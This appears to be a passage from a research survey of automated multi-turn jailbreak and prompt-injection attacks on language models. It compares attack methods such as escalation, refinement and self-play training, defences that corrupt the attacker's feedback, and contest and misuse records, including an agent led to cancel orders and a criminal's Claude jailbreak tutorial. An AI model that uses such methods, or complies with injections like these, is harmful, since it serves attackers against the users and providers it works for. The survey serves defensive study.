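The three-judge test may underrate attacks with lenient judges. Such an attack stops as soon as its own judge approves a reply, so it never uses the remaining exchanges to find one that the other two judges would also accept. Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door might score somewhat better with a stricter judge inside the loop. The budget also limits only the number of exchanges, not the attacker's own computation, so X-Teaming's planning doesn't count toward it.

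### Prompt writing, refinement and flow control

To find out which parts of an attack matter, Zhang and colleagues swapped components between the five attacks. They started with Crescendo and replaced its prompt writer, then its method of refining failed prompts, and finally its flow control (the rules for when to continue, retry, restart or stop). At each stage they kept the best version found so far.

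Prompt writing made the largest difference. Success dropped substantially when any other attack's prompt writer replaced Crescendo's. Refinement and flow control had smaller effects, and X-Teaming's versions of both improved on the originals.

The two strongest prompt writers, from Crescendo and X-Teaming, write each message after seeing the target's last reply, while the other three attacks prepare their messages in advance. This suggests that reading replies helps. But the writers also differ in their instructions and examples, and all were tested with Crescendo's other components, which may have suited Crescendo's own writer best.

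Another experiment tested whether an attack needs many different plans, and resampling one good set of instructions did about as well as writing many plans. X-Teaming's prompt writer received a new plan for each run, while Crescendo's kept the same general instructions and relied on random sampling for variety. Both used X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. Over 15 runs, Crescendo's writer found most of its successes early, and X-Teaming's gradually caught up to a similar success rate. Separate plans made the opening messages slightly more varied, but the difference almost disappeared when Zhang and colleagues averaged over whole conversations.

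Combining Crescendo's prompt writer with X-Teaming's other components produced an attack that beat both originals on 19 of 21 target models. On GPT-5, its success rate was 38.7%, compared with 32.7% for X-Teaming and 25.2% for Crescendo. The two exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, where Crescendo alone did slightly better. On Gemini 3 Pro, the combination beat Crescendo by a single request. Only the five-point judge scored this test, so the standard for success was less strict than in the three-judge comparison.

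### Conversations and repeated single prompts

The controlled tests of the five attacks do not show whether a conversation works better than the same number of separate prompts. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* that it mostly does not. They found automated multi-turn attacks roughly equivalent to resampling single-turn attacks several times.

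*MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks, reports the opposite. With one attempt each, its conversations of two to six turns exposed more failures than single prompts written by ADV-LLM, the attacker that Sun and colleagues trained on its own successes. But a six-turn conversation sends six messages in one attempt, compared with one for ADV-LLM. ADV-LLM does far better with repeated tries, so allowing it five or six would have made the comparison fairer.

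*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) describes a closer match, in which each multi-turn attack gets one conversation of at most five turns and PAIR gets five queries. Even with equal budgets, PAIR could use its queries poorly, depending on how they are divided between streams and rounds. PAIR's developers found that jailbreaks were most likely in the first or second round of a stream, so one stream of five rounds may do worse than five streams of one round.

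Panfilov and colleagues gave Crescendo and three single-turn attacks the same query budget and scored every reply with HarmBench's classifier. PAIR and TAP did better than Crescendo overall, but Crescendo and the persuasion attack PAP did better on the more resistant targets. Panfilov and colleagues think Crescendo's original results owed much to its attacker model, GPT-4, which was far stronger than many of the attacker models they used. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Crescendo was the strongest of five multi-turn attacks on three of the four targets, so its losses to PAIR and TAP are evidence against a general advantage for multi-turn attacks.

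Training the attacker does not seem to give multi-turn attacks a large advantage either. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to jailbreak another AI agent. One version could send up to three messages, while the other could send only one, with a larger token budget. On the hardest tasks, success rates during training peaked at 77.4% for the multi-turn attacker and 73.1% for the single-turn attacker. The single-turn attacker did not use its extra space and settled on prompts of about 70 tokens, similar in length to those of the multi-turn attacker. These tasks may have had short solutions, in which case the result is weak evidence about goals that need more preparation.

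### Conversations folded into one prompt

If the target's replies matter less than the attacker's messages, the messages should still work when sent all at once. *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 537 human-written jailbreak conversations. The researchers combined the attacker's messages from each conversation into one prompt, using three fixed layouts, and left out the target's replies.

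| Target | Original conversation | Single prompt, range over three layouts | Best of the three layouts for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2% to 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 83.2% to 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8% to 88.8% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2% to 63.1% | 70.6% |

The paper's headline gain of 17.5 percentage points, on GPT-4o, comes from comparing the best of three prompt layouts with one conversation. Individual layouts ranged from 14.3 points better than the conversation on GPT-4o to 7.8 points worse on Llama 3 70B, where all three did worse.

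The last column also shows that tries with different layouts are not independent. If the three layouts had worked independently on GPT-4o, at least one would have succeeded on about 99% of requests. The actual figure was 89.0%, because all three tended to fail on the same requests.

Ha and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it scored at least 0.25 out of 1 on StrongREJECT. When they counted only perfect scores, the success rate against GPT-4o-mini was 31.7% for the conversations and 15.6% to 22.9% for the single prompts. The single prompts therefore usually preserved some harmful content, but on this model they produced fewer complete answers. They averaged 1,096 tokens, compared with 2,732 for the conversations, including the target's replies.

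Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested how many of the attacker's messages an attack needs, whereas folding a conversation into one prompt keeps them all. They took successful conversations, removed messages from the beginning and sent the rest to the target in a new conversation, where it wrote fresh replies. The effective horizon is the smallest number of final messages that reaches about the same score as the original conversation. The effective-horizon ratio is that number divided by the original number of messages.

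For a two-turn conversation, this ratio can only be 0.5 or 1. The average was 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for another attack, TROJail. The final message alone was therefore enough in about 54% and 64% of cases:

share needing only the last message = 2 × (1 − average ratio)

Longer conversations usually needed about half their messages. In a larger run with 1,500 requests, X-Teaming succeeded in exactly five turns on 111, and those conversations needed an average of 51% of their messages, or between two and three.

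The procedure probably makes conversations look somewhat more compressible than they are, because it tries several lengths for each conversation and takes the shortest that works. If the target's replies vary, one of the shorter versions may succeed by chance. Wei and colleagues also point out that an attacker may have needed the dropped messages to discover the later ones.

Both studies used conversations that had already succeeded against some model. Their results show that a known attack can often be shortened, but they do not measure how many messages it takes to find an attack.

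### Escalation and persistence

The strongest evidence for conversational attacks comes from controlled experiments by Li and colleagues. They tested whether the way an attack organises its harmful aim matters, or whether any long conversation weakens a model's refusals.

The first experiment compared three approaches. One sent the harmful request directly. Another, persistence, repeated it up to ten times, with light rewording after each refusal. The third, Foot-in-the-Door, escalated gradually within ten turns.

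| Target | Direct request | Persistence | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Escalation beat persistence by at least 35 percentage points on every model. Repetition alone achieved very little. Direct requests to GPT-4o succeeded 12% of the time. Ten independent tries at that rate would have succeeded on 72% of requests, but persistence succeeded on only 18%.

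This does not contradict the finding by Yang, Lee and colleagues, because the baselines are very different. Persistence rewords a plain request, while a resampled single-turn attack disguises the request in a new way each time. Persistence also takes place in one conversation, where earlier refusals may make further refusals more likely if they stay in the target's context. Resampling starts a new conversation each time, and Foot-in-the-Door deletes refused requests. The experiment shows that escalation works better than asking again, but does not settle whether it works better than ten good single prompts.

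The judging is another reason for caution. GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5, and a request counted as a success if any reply in the conversation scored 4 or more. Li and colleagues measured a 71% success rate for Foot-in-the-Door on GPT-4o this way, but Zhang and colleagues measured only 17.6% when they required three judges to agree. The two teams used different requests and versions of the attack, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, stricter judging could greatly change the size of the advantage.

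A second experiment varied the order of the messages but held their number constant. Before the final request, the program sent questions that became steadily more harmful, repeated only mild questions, or sent questions of mixed severity in random order. The test used 50 final requests from AdvBench.

| Target | Rising order | Mild questions only | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
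| Vicuna 13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |
| Llama 3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |

Rising order clearly beat both alternatives only on Llama 3, where it succeeded on 17 more requests than random order. On Gemma, it clearly beat mild questions but led random order by just three requests. On Qwen2, it led by two requests. It tied with mild questions on both Vicuna models and with random order on Mistral, although the paper's text describes it as the strongest on all seven models.

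The order of the questions therefore mattered most on one of the more resistant models and made little difference on some of the easier ones. Vicuna is an odd case, since a random order made the attack much less successful, but escalating questions worked no better than mild ones. In a follow-up test, Li and colleagues changed only how quickly the questions escalated. The best pace differed between models, so using a single pace can understate how well escalation works on some of them.

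Another comparison used three versions of X-Teaming with the same limits on turns and retries. The simplest followed a fixed plan, the next adjusted its plan in response to feedback, and the last used the full set of cooperating roles. On GPT-4o, the three versions succeeded on 54%, 64% and 82% of requests, respectively, and the order was the same on three other models. This is good evidence that more active planning helps when the number of messages is fixed. However, the more active versions also did more planning on the attacker's side, so the total computation was not equal.

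### Corrupting the attacker's feedback

Comparing complete attacks gives only indirect evidence about the effect of feedback. A more direct test is to interfere with the feedback and measure how much less often the attack succeeds. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this with a defence that rewrites the target's replies before the attacker's side receives them. Its team overlaps with those of *MT-JailBench* and *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*.

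The rewriting is meant to preserve a reply's meaning but change how it looks to a judge. Suppose a program is trying to get a confident weather forecast, and the target replies, "I can't tell whether it will rain." A rewriter could turn this into "It is absolutely certain that nobody can tell whether it will rain." The reply still contains no forecast, but a judge that rewards confident wording may score it highly. The program then builds on a failed attempt or stops as if it had succeeded.

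Gong and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to rewrite a target model's replies so that judges would rate them as more harmful. A separate language model checks that the original and the rewrite each imply the other, and the rewriter tries again if they don't. The researchers calculated the success rate by judging the target's original reply at the point where the attack ended, not the rewritten one. All attacks targeted GPT-4o.

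| Attack | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 81.8% | 12.0% |
| Chain of Attack | 75.5% | 6.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 37.1% | 2.5% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 24.1% | 5.0% |
| X-Teaming | 73.0% | 17.0% |
| PAIR | 64.0% | 30.0% |
| TAP | 80.2% | 36.0% |

The average success rate of the five multi-turn attacks fell from 58.3% to 8.6%. The best conventional defence tested, a classifier that screens for harmful text, reduced it to 40.4%. PAIR and TAP held up better, though their success rates still fell by more than half. They were tested on requests from AdvBench instead of HarmBench, so the number of turns may not be the only reason for the difference.

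Some of the effect comes from attacks that stop too early. When X-Teaming could continue after a top score, its success rate under the defence rose from 17.0% to 30.8%, still far below the 73.0% it reached without the defence. Training the rewriter to make replies look less harmful also lowered X-Teaming's success rate, to 34.8%, and X-Teaming spent more steps refining its prompts. Both tests suggest that misleading scores hinder the search even when they do not end it.

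Changing the attacker's judge weakened the defence but did not eliminate its effect. With a four-point scale, the defence cut X-Teaming's success from 51.6% to 6.4% when GPT-4o was the judge, from 59.8% to 25.3% with Gemini 3 Flash, and from 65.2% to 34.8% with GPT-5.4. Warning the judge that someone might have rewritten the replies did not help the attacker, which still succeeded on only 17.0% of requests.

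These results show that badly wrong feedback weakens the attacks, but not how much useful feedback helps them, because an attacker that trusts false scores might do worse than one that ignores all scores and sends varied prompts. Measuring the benefit of useful feedback would require a version of each attack with no feedback and the same number of messages, like the one Jiang and colleagues ran for ECLIPSE when they removed its history of earlier suffixes.

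The results also seem to conflict with those of Panfilov and colleagues, who found that changing the judge inside PAIR hardly affected its success. But nobody was trying to deceive the judges in that study, and the researchers checked every reply afterwards, while Gong and colleagues checked only the reply on which the attack ended. Part of the drop under the defence may therefore come from PAIR failing to select good prompts rather than failing to write them.

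Gong and colleagues note that the defence is unlikely to stop prompts that an attacker has prepared on another model, since those need no feedback from the defended one. The defence also has a drawback for ordinary users, as scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test, fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10. However, a judge model assigns those scores, and the rewriting may distort them. Scores barely changed on a test of following exact instructions, which uses no such judge.

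### The capability gap

A fair comparison must also control for the attacker model. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a median line to their attacker and target pairs. On that line, the predicted success rate against a target that scores 60% on MMLU-Pro rises from about 10% to 31% when the attacker's score goes from 40% to 60%, with the same method and number of messages. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by using DeepSeek-V3 as the helper model in all their experiments.

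The attack method still matters at a given capability gap. When Panfilov and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each of their four attacks, TAP generally had the highest success rate across large gaps. A better method lets a weaker attacker succeed against a stronger target, so the median line depends on the methods available when it was fitted as well as on the models.

More than 150 of the pairs had a closed reasoning model as the target. All of these targets scored higher than every attacker. A curve fitted only to Qwen2.5 models closely predicted the results of attacks on these targets. In pairs with a gap below −3.5, such as an attacker scoring 20% and a target scoring 90%, no attack succeeded on more than 20% of requests.

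This is weaker evidence of cause than the experiment with rewritten replies. Panfilov and colleagues chose which models to pair, but they could not change a model's capability while holding everything else fixed. More capable targets are often newer and may have had better safety training. The early Llama models that did not fit the median line show that safety training can matter independently of capability. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that these models deviated because Llama 2 tended to refuse too much and Llama 3 was trained against attacks. Later Llama models returned to the general pattern.

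They also used the median line to forecast how well human attackers will do, assuming a human tester would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. Against a target that scores 95%, the line predicts success on about 11% of requests. The forecast treats a person like a language model with the same test score and fixed methods. Unlike most attacks in the study, people can reuse a trick from one request on the next.

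Specially trained attackers are another exception, as Panfilov and colleagues anticipated. A general knowledge test does not measure what an attacker has learned about one target. For an attacker scoring 45% on such a test and a target scoring 90%, the line predicts a success rate below 1%. Yet SEMA-Auto, whose 7-billion-parameter attacker was trained against GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 38.4% of requests against that model with one conversation each.

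## Tests and incidents on deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far measured how often attacks on a model succeeded. Commercial products also have safeguards around the model. Providers run classifiers over prompts and replies, monitor accounts for suspicious patterns and ban users. An attacker can therefore lose access after failed attempts, as Limbach and colleagues did when OpenAI suspended their account.

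A test on a product shows whether an attack gets past all of these layers together, but an outsider often can't tell which layer stopped a failed attack. Outsiders also can't work out how often attacks succeed in everyday use, because only the provider has a record of the failures. Three published jailbreaks could be the result of ten attempts or ten million. Most public evidence therefore comes from developers' own tests, organised contests, and a few detected cases of misuse.

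### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, to find and patch weaknesses in its browser agent. The attacker's successor, GPT-Red, appeared in July 2026. Training it took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, according to *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026).

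GPT-Red mainly looks for prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user wants something that the developer has forbidden. In an indirect prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by hiding instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf, such as an email or a web page. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a cake recipe from a page that contains a hidden instruction to reply in Latin. If the assistant does so, the injection has worked, even though the Latin is harmless. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that an injection can aim at any behaviour the user didn't want, so no single judge can cover every goal.

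However, success at one particular goal can be easier to check than success in a jailbreak. A program can test whether an agent sent a certain email, but someone has to judge whether a harmful answer is useful. GPT-Red also practised jailbreaks, using a guide to score how harmful the replies were, but Wallace and colleagues say it has had less training on them. Its results are therefore only indirect evidence about jailbreaking.

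### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a method called self-play, in which the attacker and several defender models learn at the same time. Each round has five steps:

1. Set up: the program chooses a task, a defender and a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text. It gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender delete a folder.
2. Practise: GPT-Red writes an injection, tries it on the defender, examines the result and revises it.
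3. Submit: GPT-Red hands in one final version. If this breaks the rules, for example by changing text that an outsider couldn't reach, the reward is zero.
4. Score: the defender meets the final version during its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the injection works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the task.
5. Update: the program adjusts both models.

This puts a multi-cycle attack inside the kind of outer training loop that academic teams have used on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* had reported that automated attackers often repeated known tactics or invented new ones that didn't work. In early self-play runs, an attacker facing a single defender likewise often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Adding defenders with different weaknesses encouraged it to look for each one's weak points.

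Wallace and colleagues also tested directly whether feedback helps. They gave an attacker model with fixed weights the same number of queries, either as independent tries or as a sequence in which it could see the earlier results. The sequence succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. Many jailbreak papers lack this comparison with resampling. But the test used attempts to override a developer's instructions, not requests for harmful content. OpenAI's system can also return the defender's full record of actions, token probabilities and comments from judges, which is more than an outside attacker would normally get.

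### GPT-Red's results

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a human contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

GPT-Red and the human contestants did not make the same effort. Contestants could choose among many scenarios and 13 anonymous models, so they did not have to make a fixed number of attempts on GPT-5.1 in each scenario. It is also unclear what the 13% measures. OpenAI calls it a share of scenarios, but Wallace and colleagues describe the same comparison as one of average attack success rates. If the figure is an average over human attempts, people may have succeeded at least once in many more than 13% of the scenarios. Wallace and colleagues also warn that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, since people may think of new kinds of attack.

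Some of GPT-Red's advantage came from being able to test attacks on the target. OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, which roughly matched the human result with a single untested attack and did much better when it could query the target. Training helped further on difficult tasks. In ten tests of stealing data from a coding agent, the two models made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

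OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The results depend heavily on the test.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% succeeded |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the contest scenarios | under 4% succeeded |
| Human attacks from the contest, replayed | none succeeded |
| Attacks and task sets deliberately kept out of training | the model resisted just over 50% to 89% |

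The last row is a harder test than the headline 0.05% figure of whether the resistance extends to new attacks. It includes the strongest half of one batch of GPT-Red's attacks, while OpenAI trained on the weaker half. Unclear tasks and grading errors also kept some scores below 100%. The new attacks in the contest scenarios ran without a real product's extra safeguards, which would probably have stopped some of them.

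GPT-Red has also attacked a live system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals against the real agent: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. Most attackers wouldn't have a simulation that resembled the real system so closely. Still, the case shows that an attacker can do its trial and error away from the target, where the provider can't see the failures.

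OpenAI has not released GPT-Red, so nobody outside the company can repeat these tests. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) notes that most teams withhold such attackers for fear of misuse, and that the one reproducible open attacker, Siren, rarely succeeds even on older models. The paper's own attacker is a group of agents that share notes as they search, and its strongest configurations still got injections past the most robust models tested. The paper favours harmless instructions for such tests, because a model that is vulnerable to injection may still refuse a dangerous instruction.

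### Human contests

Unlike incident reports, contests provide a count of failed attempts. The security company Gray Swan has run such contests since September 2024 on a platform called the Arena, where people win prizes for breaking anonymous models.

| Contest | Models | Attempts | Successes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025, harmful behaviour by agents | 22 | 1.8 million | 3.4% |
| Late 2025, indirect prompt injection | 13 | 271,588 | 3.2% overall, 0.5% to 8.5% by model |
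| November 2026, Hazard Hunt | 26 tested, 24 ranked | 5.7 million | 2.8% overall, 0.3% to 11.4% by model |

The spring 2025 figures come from Gray Swan (2025), and those for November 2026 from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The November figures count every user message as an attempt. The goals and rules differed, so the rows don't show a trend. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the late 2025 contest, whose scenarios OpenAI later reused for GPT-Red. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user in its final answer. This standard is strict, but contestants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack, which real attackers usually can't.

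A persistent attacker can eventually succeed even when the success rate per attempt is low. The rates also combine attempts by beginners and experts, and Dziemian and colleagues think a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results.

Models have become harder to break since the first contest. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that in 2024 some Chinese open models were broken within minutes, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours but were usually broken within about a day. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute broke every frontier system they tried, but that for some models the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months.

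Davies also found that scores on capability tests explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Panfilov and colleagues had found a much closer relationship between capability and resistance in their automated attacks. The results may differ because commercial developers spend very different amounts on safeguards.

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with a $300,000 contest on indirect prompt injection, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), contestants attack production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools in a real product. Fredrikson told Kahn that attacks on agents require more technical skill than attacks on chatbots, so fewer people are able and willing to carry them out. Developers therefore have more reason to automate these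 attacks, though they still depend on people for ideas. Gray Swan uses attacks from the Arena in its tests of new models.

### Practice on small open models

Fredrikson discussed the transfer of jailbreaks to closed products on a podcast in September 2026. CyberScoop's summary of the episode, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, mentions jailbreaks that were found on small open models and transferred directly to frontier systems, but it names no models or dates. Fredrikson helped introduce GCG, so he may have been talking about its first transfer results in 2023. His statement shows that local search has worked on leading products, but not that it still does.

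Later evidence suggests that a small, weakly defended model is a poor choice for developing attacks to use on other models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped analyse the late 2025 contest, reports in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attacks on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. People wrote these injections, so gradient suffixes could behave differently. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity* (2025) found that jailbreaks transferred more often when they were strong on the first model and when the two models were similar.

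Dziemian and colleagues also published 95 attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen but on no closed model. The organisers released only attacks that had failed to transfer, so the number can't be used to estimate how rarely attacks transfer.

Limbach and colleagues' attacker is a partial exception to this pattern, since it was trained on Qwen and still did well against a commercial GLM model. But it generated many new prompts for each request, so a trained attacker may transfer even when a single fixed prompt would not.

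### The cost of a reusable jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to break four commercial models. Its program automatically combined known jailbreak components and sent several hundred thousand prompts (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Success meant finding one jailbreak that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

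Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break, at $58 for a jailbreak that worked in every area tested and $24 for one that worked in cybersecurity alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no jailbreak that worked in every area for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its program would cost over $14,000. Franco's TAP experiment succeeded on 5% of requests to Fable 5, but this is compatible with FAR.AI's result because Franco counted any prompt that worked on a single request.

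These prices are for an attacker who puts in little effort. An expert who could learn from successful attempts found about ten times as many reusable jailbreaks on some models. The feedback may have helped, but the expert also had knowledge that the program lacked, and the test doesn't separate the two effects. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, so a model with no recorded jailbreak could still have one.

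### Open models that comply

Attackers may not need to search for a jailbreak if another model will answer without one. In September 2026, Scale AI sent 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse to six models. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, report that the worst performer, an open-weight model, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model produced violations on fewer than 16%, and the best two on fewer than 1%.

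People wrote all the prompts in advance, using 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Each prompt was a single message and was not revised after a refusal. The test measures how models respond to a fixed set of fairly simple attacks, and a loop might do considerably better against the closed models. A language model decided what counted as a violation, which is difficult in cybersecurity because defenders and attackers make many of the same requests.

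The result for the open model probably understates what an attacker could get from it. Anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, as Panfilov and colleagues did, and then needs no jailbreak. Oathout and colleagues conclude that attackers whose requests are refused will switch to a more permissive model.

That works only if the permissive model is good enough for the task. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation* (2025) presents two sets of harmful tasks that frontier models consistently refused and weaker open models couldn't do. For such tasks, an attacker still has a reason to jailbreak a closed model. Open models have improved since 2025, so they may now be able to do some of these tasks.

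### Documented misuse

Many of the known cases involve automation, but they show little sign of automated jailbreaking. Oathout and colleagues cite Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty organisations. The AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, with people intervening only at a few decision points. This describes how the group automated its attacks on the organisations, not how it got the model to cooperate.

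In *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, Mascellino (2026) reports research by the security company Cato Networks on a Russian-speaking criminal known as Trim. In March 2026, Trim posted a tutorial with six ways to get around Claude's safeguards. By June, Trim was advertising a tool that used jailbroken Claude and the open model GLM-5 to scan websites for weaknesses. Trim had bought access to Claude from a reseller for $4, which suggests that a ban would have cost Trim little.

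Trim claimed that one of the methods worked in 90% of attempts, but the claim comes from a forum post, and Trim later sold a product based on the methods. If Claude kept refusing, the tutorial recommended other models, including GLM-5 and Kimi. Mascellino describes no attacker model, no judge and no program that revised the prompts, so the jailbreaks appear to have been techniques a person could apply by hand.

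Two cases are too few to rule out criminal use of automated loops. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak to the developer, which makes it hard for them to add to the record. The article also reports that the US government shut off access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak limited to cybersecurity. Even a provider with complete logs may not be able to tell how an attacker found a prompt. A loop that queries the product directly leaves failed attempts in the logs, but a readable prompt that a program found on a local model can look like one a person wrote.
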